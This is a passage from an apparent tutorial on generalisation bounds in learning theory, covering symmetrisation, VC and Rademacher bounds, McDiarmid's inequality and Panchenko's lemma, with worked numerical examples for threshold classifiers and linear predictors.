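We can now put the pieces together. The list has at most m(2n) representatives, where m is the growth function, and each fails with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). The union bound multiplies the two. The product is the same for every pooled sample, so averaging over pooled samples changes nothing, and the two-sample lemma contributes a final factor of 2:

P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

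For thresholds with n = 10,000, m(2n) is 20,001. Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.05 gives

exp(1,250 ε²) = 4 × 20,001 / 0.05 = 1,600,080.

The natural logarithm of 1,600,080 is 14.29, so ε² = 0.01143 and ε = 0.107. With probability at least 0.95, every threshold has a true risk within 0.107 of its training error. The threshold with a training error of 0.08 therefore has a true risk of at most 0.187.

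Reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises ε only to 0.123, and a class with twice as many labellings would have ε = 0.109. The sample size has a much larger effect, and about 44,000 observations would be needed to halve ε.

The growth function enters the proof only as an upper limit on the number of labellings of the pooled sample. Bousquet and colleagues use the expected number instead, which gives a smaller bound for some distributions. If the results have a continuous distribution, the pooled points are all distinct and thresholds always produce exactly 2n + 1 labellings, so nothing changes. But if the laboratory rounds results to one decimal place between 0.0 and 10.0, there are at most 102 labellings for any n, and ε falls to 0.085. (In that case there are only 102 different classifiers anyway, and the plain union bound, with no ghost sample, gives 0.020.)

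Much of the 0.107 comes from the inequalities rather than the counting. In *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) keep the exact hypergeometric probabilities, solve for the risk numerically, and compare the two samples without halving ε. Their bound depends on the number of training errors and holds for all hypotheses at once. For a threshold with 800 errors on 10,000 observations and a ghost sample of the same size, it limits the true risk to about 0.100 instead of 0.187, using the same growth function and union bound.

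The bound improves partly because the comparison uses the whole gap and the exact distribution accounts for the finite pool. The third reason is that the error rate of a hypothesis that errs 8% of the time fluctuates less than that of one that errs half the time, which is the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Leboeuf and colleagues also show that applying Hoeffding's inequality to their exact tail recovers a bound of Vapnik's type.

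### A second symmetrisation

Nowak, like many textbooks, adds another step, which removes the ghost sample from the proof once it has done its work. Write ℓ_h(zᵢ) for the loss of h on the i-th training observation and ℓ_h(zᵢ′) for its loss on the i-th ghost observation. After the random swaps, the event is that

| (1/n) Σ σᵢ (ℓ_h(zᵢ) − ℓ_h(zᵢ′)) | > ε/2

for some h. By the triangle inequality, this can happen only if the signed average over one of the two samples exceeds ε/4 in absolute value. The two signed averages have the same distribution, so separating them costs a factor of 2. Together with the factor from the two-sample lemma, this gives

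P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 P( sup | (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ) | > ε/4 ).

Now we may condition on S alone. The signs are still random when S is fixed, and the signed average depends on h only through its predictions on S. There are at most m(n) labellings to consider. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²/4) = 2 exp(−nε²/32), and the result is

P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 8 m(n) exp(−nε²/32).

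For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the number inside the logarithm is 8 × 10,001 / 0.05 = 1,600,160, almost the same as before. The exponent is a quarter as large, so ε doubles to 0.214. For the cut-off with training error 0.08, the bound on error for unseen data rises from 0.187 to 0.294.

The extra step lets us count labellings of n points instead of 2n, but it weakens the exponent and never gives a smaller ε. Vapnik and Chervonenkis observe that the number of labellings of a combined sample is at most the product of the numbers for its two parts, so m(2n) is at most m(n)². Using 2n points instead of n therefore at most doubles the logarithm of the count, which increases ε less than dividing the exponent by four does.

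This step leaves a simpler supremum to study. It measures how closely the errors of some hypothesis can match a random pattern of signs, and the only observations it involves are those in the training sample. Without the absolute value, its expected value is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses.

### Hypotheses with no training errors

Suppose the best cut-off makes no mistakes at all on the 10,000 training observations. The 1971 bound still gives 0.107. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, adapt the argument to this case and get a much better result: the probability that some hypothesis in H has training error 0 and true risk above ε is at most

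2 m(2n) 2^(−nε/2).

The theorem doesn't assume that H contains a perfect hypothesis. It applies to whichever hypotheses happen to fit the training sample without error.

**The ghost sample.** Suppose such a hypothesis, h₀, exists for a fixed training sample. On average, it makes more than nε errors on the ghost sample. Blumer and colleagues show that it makes at least nε/2 ghost errors with probability at least one half, provided that nε ≥ 2. They use Chebyshev's inequality for nε ≥ 8 and check the remaining cases with the exact binomial formula. For n = 10,000, the condition is ε ≥ 0.0002, whereas the general lemma needed ε ≥ 0.0142. Chebyshev's inequality works for smaller ε here because the variance of the number of errors is no larger than its mean, and is therefore small when errors are rare.

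**The count.** Now fix the pooled sample and take a representative with k errors on it, where k is at least nε/2. To have no training errors, it needs all k errors to land in the ghost half. The proportion of permutations that do this is

C(n, k) / C(2n, k) = n/(2n) × (n − 1)/(2n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)/(2n − k + 1).

Every factor is at most one half, so the product is at most 2^(−k), and so at most 2^(−nε/2). *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses random swaps for this step. If the k errors lie in k different pairs, all k must land in the ghost half, which has probability 2^(−k). If two errors share a pair, one of them always lands in the training half, so the event is impossible.

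The union bound over m(2n) labellings and the factor of 2 from the ghost sample complete the proof. For thresholds, we solve

2 × 20,001 × 2^(−5,000 ε) = 0.05,

which gives 5,000 ε = 19.61 and ε = 0.0039. We can also follow this in whole errors. If a cut-off has a true risk above 0.0039, then at least half the time it makes 20 or more ghost errors. The chance that 20 given errors all land in the ghost half is less than one in a million. Multiplying by 20,001 labellings gives about 2%, and doubling that gives about 4%, just under the permitted 5%.

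Here are the values of ε from all three bounds for thresholds, with δ = 0.05:

| n | 1971 bound | With second symmetrisation | No training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.880 | above 1 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.310 | 0.619 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.214 | 0.0039 |
| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.00046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.00005 |

The last column is so much smaller because a hypothesis with few errors is unlikely to do much better on the training half than on the ghost half by luck. A cut-off that is wrong on 8% of the 20,000 pooled points makes 1,600 errors, and in about 31% of random deals the ghost half receives at least 20 more of them than the training half. If a cut-off makes only 20 errors in total, a surplus of 20 requires all of them to land in the ghost half.

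In the general case, the bound must allow for ordinary fluctuations in the error rates, which are of order 1/√n, so the ε for thresholds shrinks like √(ln n / n). When the training error is zero, each additional pooled error at least halves the probability of the event, and ε shrinks like (ln n)/n. Ten times as much data divides ε by about three in the general case and by eight or nine when the training error is zero.

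Blumer and colleagues also turn their bound into an explicit sample size. For a class of VC dimension d, it is enough to have

n ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the convenient formula requires 8,276 observations. Solving the original inequality numerically shows that about 3,630 are enough, less than half as many.

This theorem doesn't cover a hypothesis with even one training error, but one mistake in 10,000 shouldn't raise the bound from 0.0039 to more than 0.1. Bounds that interpolate between the two cases avoid this jump. With a ghost sample of size n, Leboeuf and colleagues' exact calculation bounds the true risk by 0.0020 for a threshold with no training errors and by 0.0024 for a threshold with one.

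## Working with expectations and random signs

The proof of the 1971 theorem bounds the probability of a large deviation directly. Another approach first bounds the average deviation over all possible training samples, then shows that few samples have a deviation much larger than the average. This approach does not require counting labellings. For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it lowers the one-sided bound from 0.104 to 0.028.

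Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* traces the use of random signs in this field to Koltchinskii (1981), Pollard (1982) and especially Giné and Zinn (1984). Random signs made Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proofs much simpler, and probabilists later used them to prove uniform versions of the central limit theorem.

### Bounding the average deviation

Let the losses lie between 0 and 1, write E for expectation, and let

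G(S) = sup (R(h) − R_S(h))

be the one-sided deviation, the most by which training error understates true risk for any hypothesis in H. The claim is that

E G(S) ≤ 2 E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ),

where the σᵢ are Rademacher signs, independent of the data. The proof has four steps.

We start by writing the population risk as a ghost average. With S held fixed, every ghost observation has expected loss R(h), so R(h) is the conditional expectation of R_S′(h), while R_S(h) is a constant. Therefore

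G(S) = sup E[ R_S′(h) − R_S(h), given S ].

Next, we move the expectation outside the supremum. For each h, the difference R_S′(h) − R_S(h) is at most the supremum of such differences over H. Averaging both sides over S′ preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side no longer depends on h, so it also bounds the largest of the left-hand sides:

G(S) ≤ E[ sup (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)), given S ].

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Averaging over S as well gives E G(S) ≤ E sup (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)). The hypothesis inside the supremum may now depend on both samples, which would invalidate the proof of the two-sample lemma but here only makes the upper bound larger. The step needs no condition like nε² ≥ 2, and no hypothesis has to attain the supremum.

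The third step inserts the signs by pairwise swaps, as before. For any fixed list of signs s₁, …, sₙ, swapping the pairs with sᵢ = −1 multiplies each difference ℓ_h(zᵢ′) − ℓ_h(zᵢ) by sᵢ for every h, without changing the joint distribution. The expected supremum is therefore the same for all 2ⁿ lists, so it equals its average over random lists:

E sup (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)) = E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ (ℓ_h(zᵢ′) − ℓ_h(zᵢ)).

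Szepesvari and Liu (2023), in *Symmetrization Lemma*, write out this argument one swap at a time, using the fact that at most n sign changes turn any list of signs into any other.

Finally, we split the supremum. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most

E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ′) + E sup (1/n) Σ (−σᵢ) ℓ_h(zᵢ).

S′ has the same distribution as S, and −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, so the two terms are equal. This gives the factor 2 and completes the proof.

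Only Jensen's inequality and the split can loosen the bound, and how much each does so depends on the class. For the earlier class of all memorising rules, with coin-flip labels, G(S) is always 1/2. Jensen's inequality raises this to 1, because some rule is right on all of S and wrong on all of S′, and the split leaves it at 1. For thresholds with n = 10,000, continuous inputs and every label equal to 0, the expected deviation is about 0.0063. Jensen's inequality raises this to 0.0089, and the split raises it further to 0.0159.

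### Rademacher complexity

Let L be the set of loss functions ℓ_h, one for each h in H. Its empirical Rademacher complexity on a sample S is

Rad_S(L) = E_σ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ),

where E_σ averages over the signs alone and leaves S fixed. Its expected Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(L), is the average of Rad_S(L) over training samples of size n. In this notation, the four steps prove that E G(S) ≤ 2 Rad_n(L).

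For zero–one loss, the complexity measures how well the class fits random labels. Bousquet and colleagues show that it equals 1/2 minus the average training error of the best hypothesis when coin flips replace the labels. A class that can fit any labels on the sample perfectly has complexity 1/2, so the bound on the deviation is 1, which is useless. Koltchinskii makes the same point about relabelled data and notes that computing the complexity is as hard as minimising training error on the relabelled sample.

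For thresholds, we can compute the complexity exactly. With labels 0 and 1, the loss is y + (1 − 2y)h(x). The first term does not depend on h and its signed sum averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the complexity. The factor 1 − 2y is 1 or −1, and multiplying a random sign by it leaves the sign random. The losses therefore have the same complexity as the predictions h(x). If we sort distinct inputs from left to right, a threshold predicts 1 on the first k points and 0 on the rest, so its signed sum is the sum of the first k signs. The complexity is therefore the expected maximum of a fair random walk of n steps, divided by n. This is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0079 for n = 10,000, which means that the best threshold gets about 49.2% of 10,000 random labels wrong. Repeated inputs cannot raise the complexity, so 0.0079 is an upper bound for every sample of that size.

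Counting labellings gives a larger value. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves Rad_S(L) unchanged, and makes each loss 1/2 or −1/2. Let N be the number of error patterns on S, and let X be the signed average for one of them. A standard calculation shows that E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)) for every λ > 0. The exponential of the largest λX is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so Jensen's inequality gives

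exp(λ E max X) ≤ N exp(λ²/(8n)).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ yields Rad_S(L) ≤ √( ln N / (2n) ), a form of Massart's lemma. With N = 10,001 this is 0.0215, nearly three times the exact value. The lemma ignores the similarity between patterns, although neighbouring thresholds differ on only one point. Chaining, a more refined technique, accounts for this similarity at every scale. For a class of VC dimension d, it bounds the complexity by a constant times √(d/n), without the logarithm of n.

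### Powers and exponentials of the deviation

The same argument bounds more than the mean. Let Φ be any convex, non-decreasing function on the non-negative numbers. Then

E Φ( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| ) ≤ E Φ( 2 sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ)| ).

Giessing (2018), in *Four Lectures on Empirical Process Theory*, proves a slightly more general form, in which a convex, non-decreasing function Φ is applied to the supremum. As before, the ghost average and Jensen's inequality show that the deviation on S is at most the conditional expectation of sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)|. Applying Φ to both sides preserves the inequality because Φ is non-decreasing, and a second use of Jensen's inequality moves Φ inside the expectation. We insert the random signs as before. To separate the two samples, we write the bound on the supremum as the average of two terms, each twice the supremum for one sample. Since Φ is convex, Φ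 of this average is at most the average of the two values of Φ, which have the same expectation.

With Φ(x) = x, this is the absolute-value version of the earlier result. With Φ(x) = x², it bounds the mean squared deviation, and the factor 2 becomes 4.

Exponential functions give a tail bound with no further tools. Giessing allows us to add a constant to each loss on the right-hand side, because constants cancel in the difference between the two samples. We subtract 1/2, take Φ(x) = exp(λx), and apply the calculation behind Massart's lemma to at most m(n) patterns and both signs of each average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t. With λ = nε, this gives

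P( sup |R_S(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 m(n) exp(−nε²/2).

For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.051. The second symmetrisation, which also counts labellings of only n points, gave 0.214 because it halves the gap twice, while the argument here halves it once.

### From the average to a high-probability guarantee

A bound on the average of G(S) does not by itself rule out that G(S) is often much larger. McDiarmid's inequality does this for any function that no single observation can change by much. Let z₁, …, zₙ be independent, and suppose that replacing zᵢ by any other value, with the rest fixed, changes f(z₁, …, zₙ) by at most cᵢ. This is the bounded-differences condition. For every t > 0, it implies

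P( f − E f ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ cᵢ² ).

To prove this, we reveal the observations one at a time and update the conditional expectation of f after each. The n updates add up to f − E f. Given the earlier observations, the i-th update has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the conditional expectation of exp(λ × update) by exp(λ²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these bounds gives E exp(λ(f − E f)) ≤ exp(λ² Σ cᵢ²/8). Markov's inequality with λ = 4t/Σ cᵢ² finishes the proof.

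For G(S), every cᵢ is 1/n. Replacing one observation changes each empirical risk by at most 1/n and leaves every R(h) alone, so the supremum also moves by at most 1/n, however large H is. The inequality becomes exp(−2nt²), exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for one hypothesis fixed in advance. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2 Rad_n(L) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

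For thresholds, this adds 2 × 0.0079 + 0.0122 = 0.028 to the training error. A cut-off with training error 0.08 therefore has a true risk of at most 0.108, compared with 0.187 under the 1971 bound. Using Massart's lemma instead of the exact complexity would increase the added term from 0.028 to 0.055.

Rad_n(L) depends on the unknown distribution. If we have no bound on it that holds for every sample, we can estimate it by Rad_S(L), which also changes by at most 1/n when one observation changes. We apply McDiarmid's inequality twice, with failure probability δ/2 each time. The first application bounds G(S) by its mean plus √(ln(2/δ)/2n). The second bounds Rad_n(L) by Rad_S(L) plus the same amount. Because the complexity appears with a factor 2, the second error counts double:

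R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2 Rad_S(L) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Bousquet and colleagues print this bound with 2 where the 3 stands, but the two applications in their proof give 3.

A single application to G(S) − 2 Rad_S(L) does slightly better. This difference has a mean of at most 0 and changes by at most 3/n, so we can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). Koltchinskii treats a similar combination this way and credits the improvement to Don Hush and Clint Scovel.

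### Linear predictors

Suppose each input is a vector x of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, and each label y is 1 or −1. A hypothesis gives x the score w·x, where w also has length at most 1, and predicts the sign of the score. We use the ramp loss, which is 1 if y(w·x) ≤ 0 and 1 − y(w·x) otherwise. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than the score does. It is also at least the zero–one loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the probability of a mistake.

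**The complexity of the scores.** Let v = (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. The signed average of the scores is w·v, and its largest value over all allowed w is the length of v. The mean length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. When we expand the square, the cross terms contain σᵢσⱼ and average to zero, so

Rad_S(scores) ≤ (1/n) √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) ≤ 1/√n.

For n = 10,000 this is 0.01 for any sample. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use the same calculation for kernel methods, which are linear predictors in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Counting labellings would give no useful bound here, since linear classifiers in a million dimensions can shatter 10,000 points.

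**Removing the loss.** The bound requires the complexity of the losses, not of the scores. The contraction principle, due to Ledoux and Talagrand, shows that applying a 1-Lipschitz function to the scores cannot increase their complexity. Write φᵢ(t) for the loss of score t against the label yᵢ. We replace φᵢ(t) by t for one observation at a time, beginning with the first. Fix all the other signs, let t₁ be the first score of a hypothesis, and let A(t) be the rest of its signed sum. The average over σ₁ of the supremum is

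½ sup ( A(t) + φ₁(t₁) ) + ½ sup ( A(u) − φ₁(u₁) ),

where t and u range over the scores of two hypotheses that we can choose separately. This equals half the supremum over pairs of A(t) + A(u) + φ₁(t₁) − φ₁(u₁), which is at most half the supremum of A(t) + A(u) + |t₁ − u₁|. That last expression stays the same if we exchange t and u, so we may assume t₁ ≥ u₁ and drop the absolute value. What remains separates into

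½ sup ( A(t) + t₁ ) + ½ sup ( A(u) − u₁ ),

the average we would have had with the score itself in place of its loss. Doing this for all n observations removes the loss completely. For a loss with Lipschitz constant K, the same argument multiplies the complexity of the scores by K.

The losses therefore have complexity at most 0.01, and with δ = 0.05 the gap between true and empirical ramp loss can be bounded in three ways:

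| Treatment of the complexity | Formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bound valid for every sample | 2 × 0.01 + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) | 0.032 |
| Estimate, McDiarmid applied once | 2 × 0.01 + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2n) | 0.057 |
| Estimate, McDiarmid applied twice | 2 × 0.01 + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n) | 0.061 |

The last two rows include an allowance for error in estimating the complexity. We do not need that estimate, because the complexity is at most 0.01 for every sample, and so is its expected value. Even an estimated complexity of zero would leave a gap of 0.037 or more in those rows.

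Estimating the complexity from the sample helps when the observed inputs are much shorter than the worst case allows. Suppose the ramp reaches zero at a score of 0.1 instead of 1, so that the loss is 10-Lipschitz. The worst-case bound is then 2 × 0.1 + 0.012 = 0.212. If the observed inputs have a root-mean-square length of only 0.3, the estimated complexity is at most 0.03, and applying McDiarmid's inequality twice gives a bound of 0.101.

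Bartlett and Mendelson developed other rules of this kind for building complex classes from simple ones. For instance, averaging hypotheses does not raise the complexity of their scores. The signed sum of a weighted average is the weighted average of the signed sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. They applied such rules to decision trees, neural networks and voting methods.

### With or without the absolute value

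Many texts define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value inside the supremum, and some also change the factor in front of the sum. Before combining a theorem from one work with a complexity bound from another, a reader has to check which definition each uses. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) define the complexity both with and without the absolute value, and prove lemmas relating the two, in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, a machine-checked version of the argument.

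| Source | Factor before the sum | Absolute value | Signs | Multiplier in the bound on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and colleagues | 1/n | no | averaged | 2 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | averaged | 1 |
| Koltchinskii | 1/n | yes | one random draw | 2, after averaging |
| Sonoda and colleagues, main definition | 1/n | yes | averaged | 2 |

The absolute value makes no difference for the linear scores, because −w is allowed whenever w is, but it does matter for losses, which are never negative. For example, a class with one hypothesis whose loss is always 1 has a deviation of 0 on every sample, and its one-sided complexity is also 0. With the absolute value, its complexity is the average of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ|, which is about 0.008 for n = 10,000.

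In the absolute-value form, the contraction bound also has an additional factor of 2 and requires φᵢ(0) = 0. Without this requirement, the bound would fail when every score is 0 and every loss is 1, because the scores would have complexity 0 and the losses would not. The ramp loss is 1 at a score of 0, so we have to subtract 1 before contracting. Bartlett and Mendelson's general theorem includes such a subtraction and accounts for its effect with a larger deviation term. Combined with their contraction rule, it gives a gap of 0.094 for the linear example instead of 0.032.

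We can get a guarantee in both directions without the absolute-value form. Exchanging the roles of S and S′ shows that the mean of sup (R_S(h) − R(h)) is also at most 2 Rad_n(L), so we can apply the one-sided bound once in each direction, with failure probability δ/2 each time. For the linear predictors, every true risk is then within 0.034 of its empirical risk.

### Choosing between the two routes

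The expectation route suits real-valued losses and classes with bounded weights, where we can bound signed averages directly but have no finite set of labellings to count. It is also the better choice for thresholds in the general case. It relies on bounded differences, so the McDiarmid step fails if the loss is unbounded, even when the symmetrisation in expectation still holds. The two-sample lemma only needs the losses to have bounded variance.

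The probability route is more convenient when the permitted gap varies between hypotheses, a case covered by the symmetrisation lemma of Szepesvari and Liu. It also gives a much tighter bound when training errors are rare. If a threshold makes no errors on 10,000 observations, the argument of Blumer and colleagues bounds its true risk by 0.0039. The McDiarmid term alone is 0.012, even for a class with a single hypothesis, because it allows for fluctuations in the worst possible loss.

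Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, point out that a bound based on the complexity of the whole class cannot recover the faster rate that holds when training error is zero. They instead use the complexity of only the hypotheses with small empirical risk. These local complexities are now a standard tool, and van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, uses them as the basis of a general method for proving learning rates.

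## Making the bound depend on the sample actually observed

The proofs so far have removed the ghost sample by replacing anything that depended on it with a worst case, such as the growth function m(2n). A sharper bound often contains a quantity that depends on the particular pooled sample, which we can't compute because the ghost half of that sample is never drawn.

The swapping step provides an example. We applied Hoeffding's inequality as if every difference Δᵢ(h), the ghost loss minus the training loss in the i-th pair, could be 1 or −1. For an accurate hypothesis most of these differences are 0. Let

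W(h) = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ(h)²,

which for zero–one loss is the fraction of pairs in which h gets exactly one observation wrong. With the pairs fixed and only the signs random, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that (1/n) Σ σᵢ Δᵢ(h) exceeds √(2W(h)t/n) by exp(−t), for every t ≥ 0. Thresholds have at most 20,001 behaviours on the pooled sample when n = 10,000. So with probability at least 1 − 20,001 exp(−t) over S and S′, every threshold satisfies

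R_S′(h) − R_S(h) ≤ √( 2 W(h) t / n ).

For a failure probability of 0.05 we need t = 12.90, which makes the right-hand side 0.051 √W(h). A cut-off that errs on 8% of each sample has W(h) of about 0.15, so its ghost error exceeds its training error by at most 0.019. This is a good bound, but the learner can't use it, because both sides involve S′ and the learner needs a bound on R(h).

### Joint, conditional and one-sample guarantees

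Call a pair of samples (S, S′) bad if the inequality fails for some threshold. We have proved a joint guarantee, which is that the probability of a bad pair is at most δ when we draw both samples. A conditional guarantee fixes S and limits

p(S) = P( (S, S′) is bad, given S ),

where only S′ is random. A one-sample guarantee is a statement such as "R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 0.03 for every h", which contains no ghost quantities and holds for all but a fraction δ of training samples. Generalisation bounds are of this last kind.

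Under a joint guarantee with δ = 0.05, p(S) can still exceed 0.05 for the sample in hand. The guarantee holds if p(S) = 0.05 for every S, but also if p(S) = 1 for one training sample in twenty and p(S) = 0 for the rest. In the second case, anyone who draws one of the unlucky samples will find the inequality false for every ghost sample.

Markov's inequality limits how common such samples are. The average of p(S) over training samples is the joint failure probability. If that is at most δ², then

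P( p(S) ≥ δ ) ≤ E p(S) / δ ≤ δ² / δ = δ.

So a joint failure probability of δ² gives a conditional failure probability below δ for all but a fraction δ of training samples. For δ = 0.05, we must prove the joint bound with failure probability 0.0025. For thresholds this raises t from 12.90 to 15.90 and the coefficient of √W(h) from 0.051 to 0.056. These increases are small because δ appears only in a logarithm. If we start instead from a joint failure probability of 0.05, we get only δ = 0.22.

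The conditional guarantee still mentions S′. One way to remove it is to show that a convenient ghost sample exists. Fix a training sample with p(S) below 1/3, and fix any h. Suppose the ghost error of h falls more than τ below R(h) with probability at most 1/3, and W(h) exceeds some number w with probability at most 1/3. These three failures cannot cover all ghost samples, so at least one ghost sample avoids them all, and for that one

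R(h) − τ ≤ R_S′(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2wt/n).

The two ends of this chain do not involve S′, so the inequality between them holds for S. If p(S) is below 1/2 and there is no W(h) to control, this is the two-sample lemma again, and its factor of 2 comes from Markov's inequality. But each additional event loosens the bound. For a hypothesis with true risk 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality gives τ = 0.0052, about a quarter of the gap we are trying to bound.

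Sometimes the second sample is real. A clinic may have 10,000 diagnosed patients and the blood test results of 10,000 others whose diagnoses it wants to predict. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) studies this setting, called transductive, in which the second sample is called the shadow sample or test sample. The clinic can count the labellings of all 20,000 results, though it cannot compute W(h) without the missing diagnoses. A joint guarantee on the error for those particular patients is useful as it stands. For the ordinary problem, with no second sample, we need a better way to remove S′.

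### Panchenko's lemma

We can't remove S′ from the two-sample inequality just by averaging both sides over it. The average of R_S′(h) is R(h), and the average of W(h) given S is a fixed function of S and the distribution, but the inequality sometimes fails, and a rare failure may be enormous. If Y is 0 with probability 0.95 and a million with probability 0.05, independently of S, then the average of Y given S is 50,000 for every S, even though it is usually 0.

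This can't happen if large failures are exponentially rare. Panchenko, in *Symmetrization approach to concentration inequalities for empirical processes*, turns this observation into a short lemma. Write (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0, so that E(X − a)₊ is the expected excess of X over the level a. Suppose that

- E(X − a)₊ ≤ E(Y − a)₊ for every number a, and
- P(Y > t) ≤ Γ exp(−γt) for every t ≥ 0, where Γ ≥ 1 and γ > 0.

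Then P(X ≥ t) ≤ Γ exp(1 − γt) for every t ≥ 0.

For the proof, suppose first that t < 1/γ. Then the claimed bound is greater than Γ, so it is at least 1 and there is nothing to prove. For larger t, take the level a = t − 1/γ, which is not negative. Whenever X ≥ t, the excess (X − a)₊ is at least 1/γ, so by Markov's inequality and the first assumption

P(X ≥ t) ≤ γ E(X − a)₊ ≤ γ E(Y − a)₊.

The expected excess of Y over a is the integral of P(Y > s) over s > a. By the second assumption, the integral is at most Γ exp(−γa)/γ. Hence P(X ≥ t) ≤ Γ exp(−γa), and since γa = γt − 1, the bound equals Γ exp(1 − γt).

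The lemma loses a factor of e, which cannot be reduced in general. Let Y be exponentially distributed, with P(Y > t) = exp(−γt), and let a = t − 1/γ, so that the mean of Y given Y > a is t. Let X equal t when Y > a, and the mean of Y given Y ≤ a otherwise. Since X averages Y over each of these two cases, it satisfies the first assumption by Jensen's inequality. It reaches t with probability exp(−γa) = exp(1 − γt), which is e times P(Y > t).

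### Averaging out the ghost sample

The corollary applies this to any two-sample inequality of the right shape. For each h, let A(h), B(h) and C(h) be quantities computed from both samples, with C(h) ≥ 0, and let Ā(h), B̄(h) and C̄(h) be their averages over S′ with S fixed. Suppose that for every t ≥ 0

P( some h has A(h) > B(h) + √(C(h)t) ) ≤ Γ exp(−γt).

Then for every t ≥ 0

P( some h has Ā(h) > B̄(h) + √(C̄(h)t) ) ≤ Γ exp(1 − γt).

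The probability in the conclusion is over S alone, so this is a one-sample guarantee.

**Removing the square root.** For u = A(h) − B(h), the inequality u > √(C(h)t) holds exactly when some λ > 0 satisfies

4λ( u − λC(h) ) > t.

If there is such a λ, then u > λC(h) + t/(4λ), and the right-hand side is at least √(C(h)t) by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Conversely, if u > √(C(h)t), we can take λ = u/(2C(h)), which makes the left-hand side u²/C(h). If C(h) = 0, any large enough λ works.

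Let Y be the supremum of 4λ(A(h) − B(h) − λC(h)) over all h and all λ > 0. Some h violates the two-sample inequality at t exactly when Y > t, so Y has the exponential tail that the lemma requires. Let X be the same supremum with Ā, B̄ and C̄ in place of A, B and C. The event in the conclusion is X > t.

For fixed h and λ, the expression is linear in A(h), B(h) and C(h), so its version with bars is its average over S′. The supremum of averages is at most the average of the supremum, so X ≤ E[Y | S]. Since (x − a)₊ is non-decreasing and convex, Jensen's inequality gives (X − a)₊ ≤ E[(Y − a)₊ | S]. Averaging over S gives E(X − a)₊ ≤ E(Y − a)₊, and the lemma completes the proof.

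The proof of the corollary in Panchenko's paper swaps the lemma's names for the two variables. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *More symmetrization. Generalized VC inequality* name them correctly, but prove the corollary for a single function and leave "there exists f" as a technical detail. Taking the supremum over h and λ together handles that detail.

Both sources also write "≥" where the statement above has ">". The difference matters for a whole class of hypotheses because a hypothesis whose loss is always 0 typically has A(h) = B(h) = C(h) = 0. With "≥", the event would then occur on every sample, and the assumption could never hold for large t.

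### Deviations scaled by the variance

We can now finish the threshold example. Take A(h) = R_S′(h) − R_S(h), B(h) = 0 and C(h) = 2W(h)/n, with Γ = 20,001 and γ = 1. The average of A(h) over S′ is R(h) − R_S(h). Let V(h) be the average of W(h). Its exact value is

V(h) = Var(h) + Var_S(h) + (R(h) − R_S(h))²,

where Var(h) is the variance of the loss of h on a new observation and Var_S(h) is the variance of its n losses on the training sample. For zero–one loss this simplifies to R(h) + R_S(h) − 2R(h)R_S(h).

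By the corollary, with probability at least 1 − 20,001 exp(1 − t) over training samples, every threshold satisfies

R(h) − R_S(h) ≤ √( 2 V(h) t / n ).

For a failure probability of 0.05 the factor e raises t from 12.90 to 13.90. The unknown R(h) appears on both sides, but we can solve for it. With a training error of 0.08 the inequality becomes

R(h) − 0.08 ≤ √( 0.00278 (0.84 R(h) + 0.08) ),

which holds only if R(h) ≤ 0.101. The 1971 bound gave 0.187, the expectation route 0.108, and the exact calculation of Leboeuf and colleagues 0.100. The factor e accounts for less than 0.001 of the result. The same inequality gives 0.0028 for a cut-off with no training errors and 0.0031 for a cut-off with one.

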